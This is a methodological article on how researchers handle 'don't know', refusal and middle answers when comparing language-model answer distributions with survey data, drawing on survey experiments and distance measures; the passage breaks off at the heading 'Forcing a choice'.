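# "Don't know", refusal and neutral answers when comparing the opinions of language models and people

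## How model opinions are compared with public opinion, and which answers cause trouble

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters ask the public. Some researchers compare the two sets of answers to learn whose views a model reproduces when nobody has told it whom to imitate. Others practise "silicon sampling", in which they give the model a description of a person (age, party, income and so on), ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions, hoping that the totals resemble a real poll. Both groups usually measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the public's. Before computing it, they have to decide how to handle "don't know" answers, refusals and middle answers, which models and people give at different rates.

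The treatment of "don't know" answers can greatly change the public opinion figures a model is scored against. In June 2025 the survey company Verasight asked 1,500 American adults about a proposal to limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that block dense housing. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them unchanged, and 29% chose "Don't know/not sure".

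One candidate is the full set of three shares. "Keep" then leads without a majority, and a model that never answers "don't know" (none of the model answers to this question did) misses a reply that nearly three people in ten gave. The other candidate is the 71% who took a side. To get their distribution, the analyst removes the "don't know" share and divides each remaining share by what is left, which is called renormalizing:

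- limit the rules: 0.28 / 0.71 = 0.394
- keep the rules: 0.43 / 0.71 = 0.606

Now "keep" has a majority of about 61%. The ratio between the two sides is the same as before, but the figure describes American adults with a view on zoning rather than all American adults. That is fine if the analyst is studying that group. An analyst who still describes the result as public opinion is implicitly assuming that the undecided would split as everyone else did.

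*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 value questions from the European Social Survey, and the median respondent answered all of them. Only two questions had nonresponse above 10%: where respondents place themselves on a left–right scale (14.9%), and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one language model also refused each of those two questions completely.

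### The human distribution

An opinion distribution is the share of people, or of a model's probability, on each answer to a question. For people, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write it as a weighted sum:

D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q)

Here h indexes the respondents, F(h, q) is a vector with a one for the option person h chose on question q and zeros for the rest, and the weights w(h) sum to one. Without survey weights, each of the n respondents has weight 1/n.

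Pollsters weight answers because some kinds of people are easier to reach than others. Suppose four people answer a yes-or-no question. Three say yes, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and one says no, with a weight of 0.5 because that person represents a group the survey under-recruited. Weighting lowers the share of yes answers from 75% to 50%. Santurkar and colleagues applied the pollster's weights when they built OpinionQA, a widely used set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls on the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) did not apply weights to the American election-survey data in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, so they describe their results as applying to the survey's respondents, not to US adults.

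Weights correct for who took part, but they don't determine how to handle item nonresponse, the survey term for when a participant gives no substantive answer to a question. The analyst can count that person's weight in a "no answer" category, or drop it and renormalize the others. If the analyst drops it, the percentages describe a slightly different group of people from one question to the next.

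### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

In a survey, each person gives one answer, and the answers together form a distribution. Researchers can also get a distribution from a single model, and they do this in three main ways.

**Next-token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard way to get survey answers from these probabilities. The researcher lists the options as A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads the probability of each letter, and divides each one by their sum so that they add up to 1. If A gets 0.40, B 0.32 and C 0.08, the sum is 0.80 and the rescaled probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

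The missing 0.20 went to tokens that were not answer letters. Some of it may have been the opening word of a refusal, which the rescaling also removes. The discarded share can be large, since Santurkar and colleagues considered their distributions meaningful when the letters held, on average, at least 30% of a model's probability. The most probable letter can also differ from the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in models of the Llama 2 and Mistral families and found frequent mismatches, some of them because the written reply declined to choose. The labels and order of the options also affect the results. Across 43 models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 3, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a bias towards whichever option was labelled A.

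**Repeated sampled answers.** The researcher asks the model for one answer at a time and counts the answers. Morris turned each of the 1,500 Verasight respondents into a short persona, asked the model to return one of the listed options word for word, and weighted its answers exactly as the human ones. Chapala and colleagues instead generated 5,441 profiles, drawing each trait separately according to its share in the survey, so some profiles combine traits that rarely occur together. The researcher can force the model to pick a listed option or let it write freely, which is the only way it can decline in its own words, and then sort the text into the options. The questionnaire software *QSTN* (2025) supports these "open generation" methods.

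**Stated percentages.** The researcher can also ask the model for the distribution of people's answers, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". If "don't know" is one of the options, its percentage is the model's estimate of how many people would choose it, and isn't evidence that the model itself would.

The choice among these methods can matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models to match the opinions of particular groups and measured the average gap on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4 scored 0.550 from its next-token probabilities and 0.229 from its stated percentages. Spreading the probability evenly over the options, which requires no knowledge of anyone's opinions, scored 0.363. GPT-4 scored 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in a single reply,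 a method that resembles repeated sampling except that each answer can depend on the earlier ones.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with 32 million simulated answers from ten openly available models. Having the model state percentages gave the closest match to the answers of groups, while making it choose one valid option predicted individuals' answers best on most of their surveys.

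But answers that match the public better do not necessarily describe the model better. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of national groups on questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest next-token probability. A model can therefore score well with a distribution whose top answer is not the one it would give itself. This may be acceptable for simulating a population, but it is a serious defect for finding out what opinions users will meet.

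### Which answers take a position

Survey data and model outputs contain many answers that don't express a clear opinion. An answer is *substantive* if it takes one of the positions the question offers, including a neutral one, and *nonsubstantive* otherwise.

| What comes back | Status | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | Nonsubstantive | The person reports having no answer |
| "Not sure" | Nonsubstantive | The person does not settle on an answer; Verasight merged this with "don't know" |
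| Refusal | Nonsubstantive | The person declines, with or without a view |
| Skipped question | Nonsubstantive | The person had the question and left it blank |
| "It depends" | Substantive where the survey offers it | The person's position varies with circumstances |
| Neutral midpoint | Substantive | The person takes a position between the opposing ones |
| Model declining in its own words | Nonsubstantive | The text is readable and takes no position |
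| Unusable output | Not an answer | The analyst cannot match the text to any option or read it as a refusal |

"It depends" is the hardest of these answers to classify. One Pew question in OpinionQA is whether private citizens should be allowed to fly drones near crime scenes, and the options are "should", "should not" and "it depends". Someone who picks "it depends" rejects both blanket rules, which is a view about drones. If a survey doesn't offer "it depends" and a respondent says it anyway, they haven't chosen any of the offered positions, and it is safest to record the reply under its own code.

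Options with similar wording can also play different roles in different questions. In the zoning question, leaving the rules unchanged is one of the two opposing sides. In an American election-survey question that Chapala and colleagues use, on government help with health insurance costs, "no change" is the middle option between "increase" and "decrease". The order of the options can mislead as well. In a Pew question about darkening one's skin for a Halloween costume, the options range from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", followed by "not sure" and "refused". A program that numbers them from one to six will score "refused" as stronger disapproval than "never acceptable".

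Surveys differ in how they collect nonanswers. Verasight listed "Don't know/not sure" among the options. Under the questionnaire for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers should not read such answers aloud and should code them only if the respondent volunteers them. The questionnaire has separate codes for "don't know", no answer or refusal, questions that did not apply, and data missing for other reasons.

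The code for questions that did not apply matters because it separates people who were never asked a question from people who were asked and did not answer. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) had three follow-up questions for which only 36% of respondents gave a valid answer. These questions went only to people who had opened their windows, so the low figure is weak evidence of reluctance to answer.

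A model can refuse by picking an offered "refused" option or by declining in its reply. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response from a model, even a refusal, encodes an opinion because it affects the user who reads it. Yet they leave refusals out of their main score and compare refusal rates separately, since a refusal has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". These positions are compatible because a reader can learn something about the model from a refusal, even if it takes none of the sides the question offers.

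Unusable output, such as a reply that breaks off early or names an option not on the list, is a failure of measurement. The 2026 pre-testing study excluded simulated answers that it could not match to an option, while Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong when scoring predictions of individuals. A program that searches only for answer letters will put clear refusals in the same category as garbled text, and readers can't separate the two from the totals.

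### Measuring the gap

Take an invented question, "How worried are you about flooding?", which everybody answers, and two invented models.

| | Very | Somewhat | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Both models put 0.20 too little probability on "very". Model A puts it on "somewhat", one step away, and Model B puts it on "not at all", two steps away. Below, P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and i indexes the answer options.

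**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

This is ½ (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20 for Model A and ½ (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20 for Model B. In each case, a fifth of the probability is on the wrong option. The measure ignores the order of the options, so it cannot distinguish between the two models.

**The 1-Wasserstein distance** is the least total movement of probability, share times distance along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. With the N options at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, it comes from the running totals, where P(≤k) is the share on option k and everything before it:

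W(P, Q) = Σ |P(≤k) − Q(≤k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1

The running totals are 0.40 and 0.70 for people, 0.20 and 0.70 for Model A, and 0.20 and 0.50 for Model B. Model A's distance is 0.20 + 0 = 0.20, and Model B's is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Of the measures here, only this one uses the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues chose it for that reason and converted it into a score between 0 and 1 by computing 1 − W/(N − 1). Model A's score is 1 − 0.20/2 = 0.90, and Model B's is 1 − 0.40/2 = 0.80.

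**The Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with their average, M = ½ (P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i)/M(i)]

If an option has a share of zero in one distribution, it adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The average of the people's and Model A's shares is 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The sum for people is 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.30) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.40) + 0 = 0.0415, and the sum for the model is 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.30) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.40) + 0 = 0.0440. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.043. **The Jensen–Shannon distance** is the square root of the divergence, √JSD(P, Q), here 0.207. Model B gets the same figures because neither measure uses the order of the options.

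Published scores are easy to misread. The same Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.043 with base-2 logarithms and 0.030 with natural ones, and papers that report the distance instead of the divergence will show a much bigger number. "Alignment" also has more than one meaning. Santurkar and colleagues use it for a score where higher is better, while Meister and colleagues use it for an average total variation distance, where lower is better.

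A model can also score well because people's answers are spread evenly over the options. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated percentages matched the answers people gave there, Mongolia came second, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolian answers and the model's were spread nearly evenly.

The best measure for a question depends on its answer options. Ahnert and colleagues used total variation for vote choice, where parties have no agreed order, and 1-Wasserstein for five-point scales. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon measures can treat "not sure" as one more category, but the Wasserstein distance requires a number for every option, and "not sure" has no obvious number.

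## What people mean when they answer "don't know"

The share of people who answer "don't know" depends on how the survey is conducted as well as on the public. Showing the option on the screen or having an interviewer ask the question can change that share by more than ten percentage points.

Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) describes a split-sample experiment, in which half of the respondents see one version of a question and half see another. Members of survey panels in the United States and Australia rated their confidence in foreign leaders, and half of them could also choose "Never heard of this person". These are the American answers about Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister:

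| Confidence in Modi | Option not shown | Option shown |
|---|---|---|
| Some | 34% | 20% |
| Not too much | 42% | 25% |
| A lot, or none at all | Similar in both halves | Similar in both halves |

Letting people say they had never heard of Modi lowered the combined share of the two mild answers by 31 points and barely changed that of the two strong ones. Without that option, many people who had never heard of him apparently picked a mild answer, although they could have skipped the question. They split about equally between the two mild answers. "Some confidence" made up 45% of the mild answers without the option (34 of 76 points) and 44% with it (20 of 45).

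This is a large effect for anyone scoring a model. Both halves came from the same public, but the total variation distance between them is at least 0.31, because at least 31% of the answers moved. GPT-4's best average gap in the test by Meister and colleagues was smaller, at 0.229, though their questions were different.

Dropping the "don't know" answers doesn't always remove the difference between people who were offered that option and people who weren't. In Australia, Pew Research Center asked people to rate aspects of China against other wealthy nations, from "the best" to "the worst", and offered "Not sure" to half of them. The share calling Chinese universities "average" was 47% without the option and 33% with it. For Chinese entertainment, the shares were 40% and 27%. The other ratings changed little. If all 14 points that "average" lost on the universities question went to "Not sure",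 and everyone in the other half gave a rating, dropping the "Not sure" answers would raise "average" to 0.33 / 0.86 = 38%. That is still nine points below the 47% in the half that didn't see the option.

Pew found that the option rarely changed how countries compared with one another. It lowered the share of Americans who expressed confidence in the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, by 11 points, but the share ranged from 16% in Argentina to 76% in the Netherlands, so the United States stayed near the low end either way. The option matters more when an analyst compares a model with one country, because 11 points may be most of the gap between them.

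### Skipping, volunteering and choosing

A Dutch experiment separated several ways of allowing a nonanswer. In February 2012, van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions*, gave 5,728 members of an online panel the same 14 opinion questions in four formats:

| Format | Average nonresponse |
|---|---|
| Question text and answer list both mention "don't know" | 16% |
| Only the answer list includes it | 14% |
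| Introduction says that people may skip questions | 1% |
| No way to continue without an answer | 0% |

Listing "don't know" as an answer accounts for most of the difference in how many people give no opinion. Letting people skip a question has very little effect, even when the survey tells them they can. On whether the United Nations has too little power, 35% chose "don't know" when it was listed, while 4% skipped the question when that was the only way to avoid answering.

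When an interviewer asks the questions, people can say "I don't know" even if it isn't offered as an answer. Pew Research Center's *Examining how survey mode affects Americans’ views of international affairs* (2021) compared answers to 78 opinion questions asked of similar American samples by phone and online in 2020. Neither version offered "don't know", but nonresponse was 5 to 12 percentage points higher by phone for four of six world leaders, and 16 points higher for the question about NATO. The differences were smaller for questions about the United States and its president. Pew suggests that the choice between phone and online matters most on subjects people rarely think about.

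The size of this effect is not settled. In *Differences in response characteristics between telephone- and web-survey modes*, Kimova, Hagan and colleagues (2024) counted "don't know" and "prefer not to say" answers to 49 questions from 8,151 people in Britain, France and Germany. The difference in rates between phone and web was statistically detectable, but they judged it too small to matter much. It may have been small partly because the questions included familiar subjects such as the national economy.

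The wording of the option probably matters too. In March 2023, 40% of American adults said they had never heard of Modi, and 24% had never heard of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans confident in Zelenskyy* (2023). A later YouGov poll, *Views on Foreign Leaders poll results*, asked for favorable or unfavorable opinions and offered "Don't know", which 70% chose for Modi and 43% for Macron. Unlike "never heard of", "don't know" is an honest answer for someone who recognizes Modi's name but has no view of him. The polls also differ in year, panel and question, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

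The Pew panel behind OpinionQA generally doesn't offer "don't know", though a few questions include "not sure". So on most OpinionQA questions, the human "refused" share is the share of people who skipped the question. A share near zero is poor evidence that nearly everyone has an opinion.

### The dispute over offering the option

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. The usual advice is to leave it out. Interviewers learn not to suggest it, and when someone volunteers it, to ask a question such as "what is your best guess?".

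The main argument for leaving out a "don't know" option is that offering it loses data and brings no benefit. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most drawn to the option, and the researchers concluded that it discourages some respondents from doing the mental work needed to report opinions they do have. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. If satisficing explains most "don't know" answers, removing the option recovers real opinions and enlarges the usable sample.

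Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose work on question wording also shaped the standard advice, described "don't know" answers as "momentary hesitancies, evasions, or signs of ambivalence" (quoted in Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues, 2021, *Using “Don’t Know” Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis*). But Schuman and Presser's own experiments had found many "floaters", people who say "don't know" when the form offers that option but give an opinion when it doesn't. They called the understanding of floaters "rudimentary".

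The opposing view goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on many political questions and answer more or less at random when asked. On this view, removing the "don't know" option leads people to report opinions they don't have. One survey respondent answered "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax, then saw the same question a few pages later without that option and complained to the researchers in writing: "I have absolutely no idea if it should be kept in place or eliminated".

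Some evidence suggests that people who answer "don't know" mean it. Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues surveyed 237 American cancer doctors about medicinal cannabis and asked them separately whether they knew enough to recommend it. Those who said no had a median of seven "don't know" answers, and those who said yes had a median of two. The doctors who treated only adults gave most of the "don't know" answers about children, which is hard to explain if respondents chose "don't know" just to save effort.

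Van de Maat used response times to test whether people choose "don't know" to save effort. If they did, they should have finished faster in the formats that listed the option, but those formats took 196 and 186 seconds on average, compared with 183 and 181 for the other two. Only the slowest format differed significantly from the rest, and its questions contained extra text to read. The times are therefore weak evidence that people think harder before choosing "don't know", but they do count against the idea that listing the option makes many people rush through the survey.

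### What happens when the option disappears

The two accounts lead to different predictions about people who would answer "don't know" but aren't given the option. If they have opinions and were saving effort, their answers should resemble everyone else's, and the balance between support and opposition should stay the same. If they have no opinion and guess, the balance should move towards 50–50, most of all among people who know little about politics, and they should be less confident in their answers.

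In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested these predictions in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 4,810 Americans from Prolific, an online panel, in late 2022. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity but was not random. They asked everyone eight support-or-oppose questions, on abortion, border security, the capital gains tax, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, transgender military service and vaccine mandates. A random half also saw a "don't know" option below the two answers, and everyone could skip questions.

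Each half was asked eight questions, which gave it 19,240 opportunities to answer. People without a "don't know" option skipped 10 times in total, while people with it gave 2,868 nonanswers (15%). Their nonanswer rate was 38.5% on the estate tax, 20% on capital gains, and between about 6% and 13% on the other issues.

**The balance of opinion hardly moved.** Average support for the policies was 67.3% without a "don't know" option and 58.8% with one, mostly because the second figure counts the "don't know" answers in the total. Removing them gives 0.588 / 0.85 = 69%, within two points of the original figure. When Elkjær and Wlezien estimated the shift issue by issue, opinion moved an average of one point further from an even split, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.12). The largest shift was three points, on vaccine mandates.

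Offering "don't know" had more effect on majorities. On the estate tax, the capital gains tax and vaccine mandates, one side had a majority among respondents who weren't offered the option, but less than half of all respondents who were. On the estate tax, "don't know" was the most common answer when it was offered. The two forms of the question can give nearly the same result on which side leads among people with a view, but may give opposite results on whether most of the public supports a policy.

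On three issues, offering a "don't know" option changed measured support much more among poorly informed people than among well-informed people. Respondents answered five factual questions about politics at the end of the survey, and Elkjær and Wlezien compared the 18% who got none or one right with the 36% who got four or five right. The option changed the less informed group's measured support by 5.6 points on infrastructure, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax, while the well-informed group's opinions stayed nearly the same. On capital gains, border security and vaccine mandates, the less informed group's support did not change in the predicted direction.

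The estate tax result also allows a rough check on the guessing explanation. With the option, 39% of less informed people who took a side wanted to keep the tax, and 56% of the group gave no answer. If that 56% had no opinion and flipped a coin when the option was absent, the share wanting to keep the tax would be:

0.44 × 0.39 + 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.45

The observed share was close to 0.49. Coin flips therefore account for about six of the ten points. The other four are within sampling error, since a ten-point effect with the reported p-value of 0.019 has a standard error of a little over four points. Some of these people may also have leaned towards "keep" because it sounded safer. People without a settled opinion often answer from whatever comes to mind, and those answers needn't split evenly.

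These shifts changed how much the two groups appeared to disagree. The gap changed by more than five points on four of the eight issues, and on infrastructure and abortion the group that seemed more supportive with one form seemed less supportive with the other. Elkjær and Wlezien found similar but weaker effects for education, income and gender. Silicon-sampling studies often check whether a model reproduces differences between groups, such as people with and without a degree, and part of the difference they use as a benchmark may come from the form.

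**People who answered were more confident when "don't know" was an option.** On a four-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure", average confidence in estate tax answers rose from 3.0 to 3.39, while confidence in minimum wage answers barely changed. The option seems to have removed the least confident answers, mostly on the estate tax, the subject people knew least about.

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have chosen "don't know" guessed at random when that option wasn't offered. The figure is 73% for the less informed group and 4% for the well-informed group. If these estimates are right, Converse's account fits people who know little about politics, and Krosnick's fits people who know a lot. But the estimates depend on the assumption that people who choose "don't know" to save effort have the same average opinions as people who answer, so they can't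 be used to test that assumption.

### Who gives nonanswers

Political knowledge is the best-documented difference between people who answer "don't know" and people who give an opinion, and it matters far more for some questions than others. In the same experiment, when "don't know" was offered, less informed people gave nonanswers 22.5% of the time and well-informed people 10.7%. The rates were 56% and 28% on the estate tax but 7% and 6% on the minimum wage, presumably because nearly everyone understands what a minimum wage is.

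Nearly six in ten Americans under 30 told Pew Research Center in 2023 that they had never heard of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over. Women and people with less formal education were also more likely to say they had never heard of the foreign leaders in the survey. In Pew's split-sample experiment, the same groups chose the "never heard of" option most often in both the United States and Australia.

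Dropping these answers can shrink a real difference between groups, or at least change what it means. Among Republicans aged 18 to 49, 30% had confidence in Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and 35% had never heard of him. Among older Republicans, 66% had confidence. The age gap among all respondents is 36 points, which reflects both disagreement about Netanyahu and unfamiliarity with him. If the analyst removes the younger people who had never heard of him, confidence among the rest rises to 0.30 / 0.65 = 46%, which is 20 points below the older group's original figure. The older group's figure would rise too, but by less if fewer of them chose "never heard of".

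Education alone doesn't reliably predict who will answer "don't know". The cancer doctors were among the most educated people surveyed, yet 70% said they didn't know enough to recommend cannabis. The subject and a person's interest in it also matter. In the Dutch survey, about 4% chose "don't know" from the list when placing themselves on a scale about euthanasia, compared with 35% on the powers of the United Nations. In the YouGov poll, 4% of Americans answered "don't know" about Donald Trump and 70% did about Modi. People also used the option selectively. In each three-question theme, at most 3% of the Dutch respondents answered "don't know" to every question.

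### What dropping the answers assumes

Statisticians distinguish several versions of the assumption that people who gave no answer resemble those who did. Let Y be a person's opinion, X the traits the survey recorded (age, education and so on), and let R be 1 if the person gave a substantive answer and 0 otherwise.

**Missing completely at random** means that the chance of answering is the same for everyone:

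P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1)

In that case, simply dropping the "don't know" answers loses some precision but introduces no bias. That case doesn't apply here because, according to the previous figures, young and less informed people answer less often.

**Missing at random, given known traits** allows the chance of answering to vary with those traits, as long as it doesn't also depend on the opinion:

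P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

Suppose half of the public is well informed. In that half, 90% answer and 60% of them support a policy. In the other half, 60% answer and 40% of them support it. Simple dropping gives:

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.39 / 0.75 = 52%

Under this assumption, the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. If the survey measured how informed people are, the analyst can recover this figure by dropping the nonanswers and then weighting each half so that it counts for 50% of the total.

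**Missing not at random** means that the chance of answering depends on the opinion, even among people with the same recorded traits. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a policy and 50 oppose it, but 15 of the opponents hide their view by answering "don't know". Dropping those 15 puts support at 50 / 85 = 59%. Weighting by age or education won't fix this if they have the same recorded traits as everyone else. Without further assumptions, the data only give a range for support, from the case where all the missing people support the policy to the case where none do.

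The best evidence for dropping nonanswers comes from experiments that compare questionnaire formats. Once van de Maat removed the nonanswers, the distributions of opinion looked similar across the four formats, and majorities changed only where the two sides were almost tied. Van de Maat concluded that the answers were missing at random. When the Dutch nonanswers stayed in the total, six of ten questions lost their majority in the formats that listed "don't know". The small average shift that Elkjær and Wlezien found also supports dropping nonanswers.

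On a seven-point question about income differences, 20% or 21% of van de Maat's respondents chose the midpoint when "don't know" was offered, compared with 28% or 30% when it wasn't. Similarly, in the Australian ratings of China, the share choosing "average" fell the most. Some people evidently choose a middle answer to say that they have no opinion, so offering "don't know" can change the shape of a distribution without changing the balance between its two sides.

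This kind of test compares the answers people give when the form offers "don't know" with the answers they give when it doesn't. Someone who hides an unpopular opinion behind "don't know" may well give the respectable answer when that option isn't there. The two distributions could then match closely even though both understate the unpopular opinion.

In a 1999 analysis of the 1992 National Election Studies, a survey of American voters, Berinsky found evidence that some opponents of school integration answered "don't know" because their view was socially unacceptable. Over a third of respondents answered "don't know" to a question about government efforts to integrate schools, and those who did answer leaned strongly in favor. Berinsky used selection models, which jointly estimate who answers and what they think, so that unmeasured reasons for not giving an opinion can be related to the opinion.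 His results also indicated that the poll overstated support for integration, because some of its opponents were counted as "don't know".

Selection models depend on assumptions, so Berinsky checked the method against an election. The same correction predicted the result of New York City's 1989 mayoral race, in which David Dinkins became the city's first Black mayor, more accurately than the uncorrected pre-election polls did. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of questionnaires because people voted in secret. But it covers racial politics in one country more than thirty years ago, and gives no reason to expect the same bias in answers about the estate tax.

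Pew Research Center's comparison of phone and online surveys gives weaker evidence that people who say "don't know" may have different opinions from those who answer. On a question about NATO, nonresponse was 16 points lower online than by phone, while the favorable share was 5 points higher and the unfavorable share 10 points higher. If the extra answers came from people who would have said "don't know" by phone, those people were unfavorable by two to one. Adding them would leave the ratio of favorable to unfavorable answers unchanged only if the people who did answer by phone were also two to one against NATO. Interviewers can affect answers in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the people who say "don't know" think differently.

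Weighting can also fail because answers about the traits are missing. In *Silent Identities*, Krell used the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, to score people's policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), rescaled here from the original 0 to 1. People who were "not sure" whether they owned a gun scored 19 to 28 points more conservative than other respondents, and people who were "not sure" about the economy scored 8 to 19 points more liberal. These are big differences, since self-described liberals and conservatives differ by about 50 points. An analyst who deletes everyone with an incomplete profile before building personas for a model would lose both groups.

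All three versions of the assumption treat "don't know" as a lid over an opinion. For someone who has never heard of Modi there is nothing underneath, and no correction can recover what this person thinks of Modi. The appropriate treatment therefore depends on why people gave the answer:

| Reason for "don't know" | Likely result of removing the option | Effect of dropping the answer |
|---|---|---|
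| No opinion | A guess, or a mild or middle answer | Limits the result to people with opinions |
| An opinion the person didn't bother to work out | Usually the real opinion | Loses data, with bias if such people lean one way |
| An opinion the person wants to hide | Possibly the respectable answer | Understates the hidden side |

A survey file records the same code for all three, so the analyst has to judge how common each one is from the subject, the question's format and, where the survey has them, answers to questions about knowledge or confidence.

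## Giving the model a way not to answer, and recording when it uses it

Pollsters decide how survey respondents can avoid giving an opinion. Analysts who put the same questions to a model decide this again when they choose the options in the prompt, the instructions around them and the program that reads the reply. These choices can make the same model appear to refuse half of the questions or none of them.

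### Listing "don't know" or "refused" as an option

In OpinionQA, the last option that models see is usually "Refused", a word the survey respondents almost certainly never saw. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 184* (2026), the questionnaire for a December 2025 survey on the same panel, explains the code behind it. Online, code 99 means "Web blank", a question the person left empty. By phone, it means a refusal. "Don't know" has a separate code, 98, which exists only for phone interviews. Interviewers have instructions not to read out either option. Pew then combines the two codes in its data, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 151 July 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) contains the same rule.

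OpinionQA's surveys are older, from 2017 to 2021, but the documents from that period agree. In the latest survey, from July 2021, panelists filled in the questionnaire online by themselves, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2021), so there was no interviewer to hear a refusal. For questions about whether various changes were good or bad for society, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 92 July 2021 Final Topline* (2021) has a column headed "No answer" where OpinionQA has "Refused". On the declining white share of the US population, 61% of people chose "neither good nor bad" and 1% gave no answer. On whether churches, colleges and large corporations were having a positive or negative effect on the country, 2% or 3% gave no answer.

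The word "Refused" in OpinionQA probably comes from the labels in Pew's data files. Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) labels code 99 "Refused" even for a question about volunteering that offered only "yes" and "no". Its instructions for the follow-up question treat "did not answer" and "refused" as the same thing.

OpinionQA therefore compares a model that can pick a nonanswer from a list with people who could only leave the question blank. Van de Maat's Dutch panelists gave far more nonanswers when the form listed "don't know" than when it only let them skip questions. Models may not react to a listed option in the same way, but this difference in format alone could produce a gap of several points between a model's refusal rate and the public's. "Refused" is also a strange answer to offer, because it's a label for recording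 what someone did. "Prefer not to say" is closer to what a respondent might choose.

The same problem affects GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. One World Values Survey question, on whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, lists "Don't know" as option F, although interviewers don't read that answer aloud. Other questions offer "DK/Refused" as a single option, so a model's choice of it could mean either "don't know" or a refusal.

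Some Pew questions offer people a nonanswer option. In its December 2025 survey, Pew Research Center asked whether the amount of news Americans consume had been rising, falling or staying about the same. Web respondents also saw "Not sure", set apart from the other answers by a blank line, and phone interviewers read out "Or are you not sure?". A model asked such a question should get that option too. But OpinionQA's question about darkening one's skin for a Halloween costume lists both "Not sure" and "Refused", which gives the model one more nonanswer option than people were offered.

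The *Ask U.S. Pilot Baseline Questionnaire*, written for a large American panel, shows web respondents "don't know" and "refused" only after they try to move on without answering. An analyst could do the same with a model by first offering only the substantive options, then repeating the question with both nonanswers added if the reply takes no position. This would separate "don't know" from refusal without suggesting either at the start.

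An analyst comparing a model's opinions with the public's should give the model the same answer options that survey respondents saw. To measure how often a model declines to answer when invited to, the analyst should list a nonanswer option, such as "don't know", and compare the results with a survey that also listed one. Asking the questions both with and without that option shows how much it changes the model's other answers, as Pew's split-sample experiments did for people.

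The position of the option matters too. When Pew reverses the order of the substantive answers for some respondents, it keeps "Not sure" at the end. OpinionQA's standard prompts also follow the survey's order, with "Refused" last. *My Answer is C* instead shuffled all the options, so "Refused" could be option B in one prompt and option E in the next. Many models favour whichever option is labelled A, so a refusal option is likely to get more probability in that position than at the end of the list. Keeping it last matches the survey, while averaging over positions better measures the model's tendency to pick it. Two models' refusal rates are comparable only if the analyst handled the option's position the same way for both.

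### Forcing a choice

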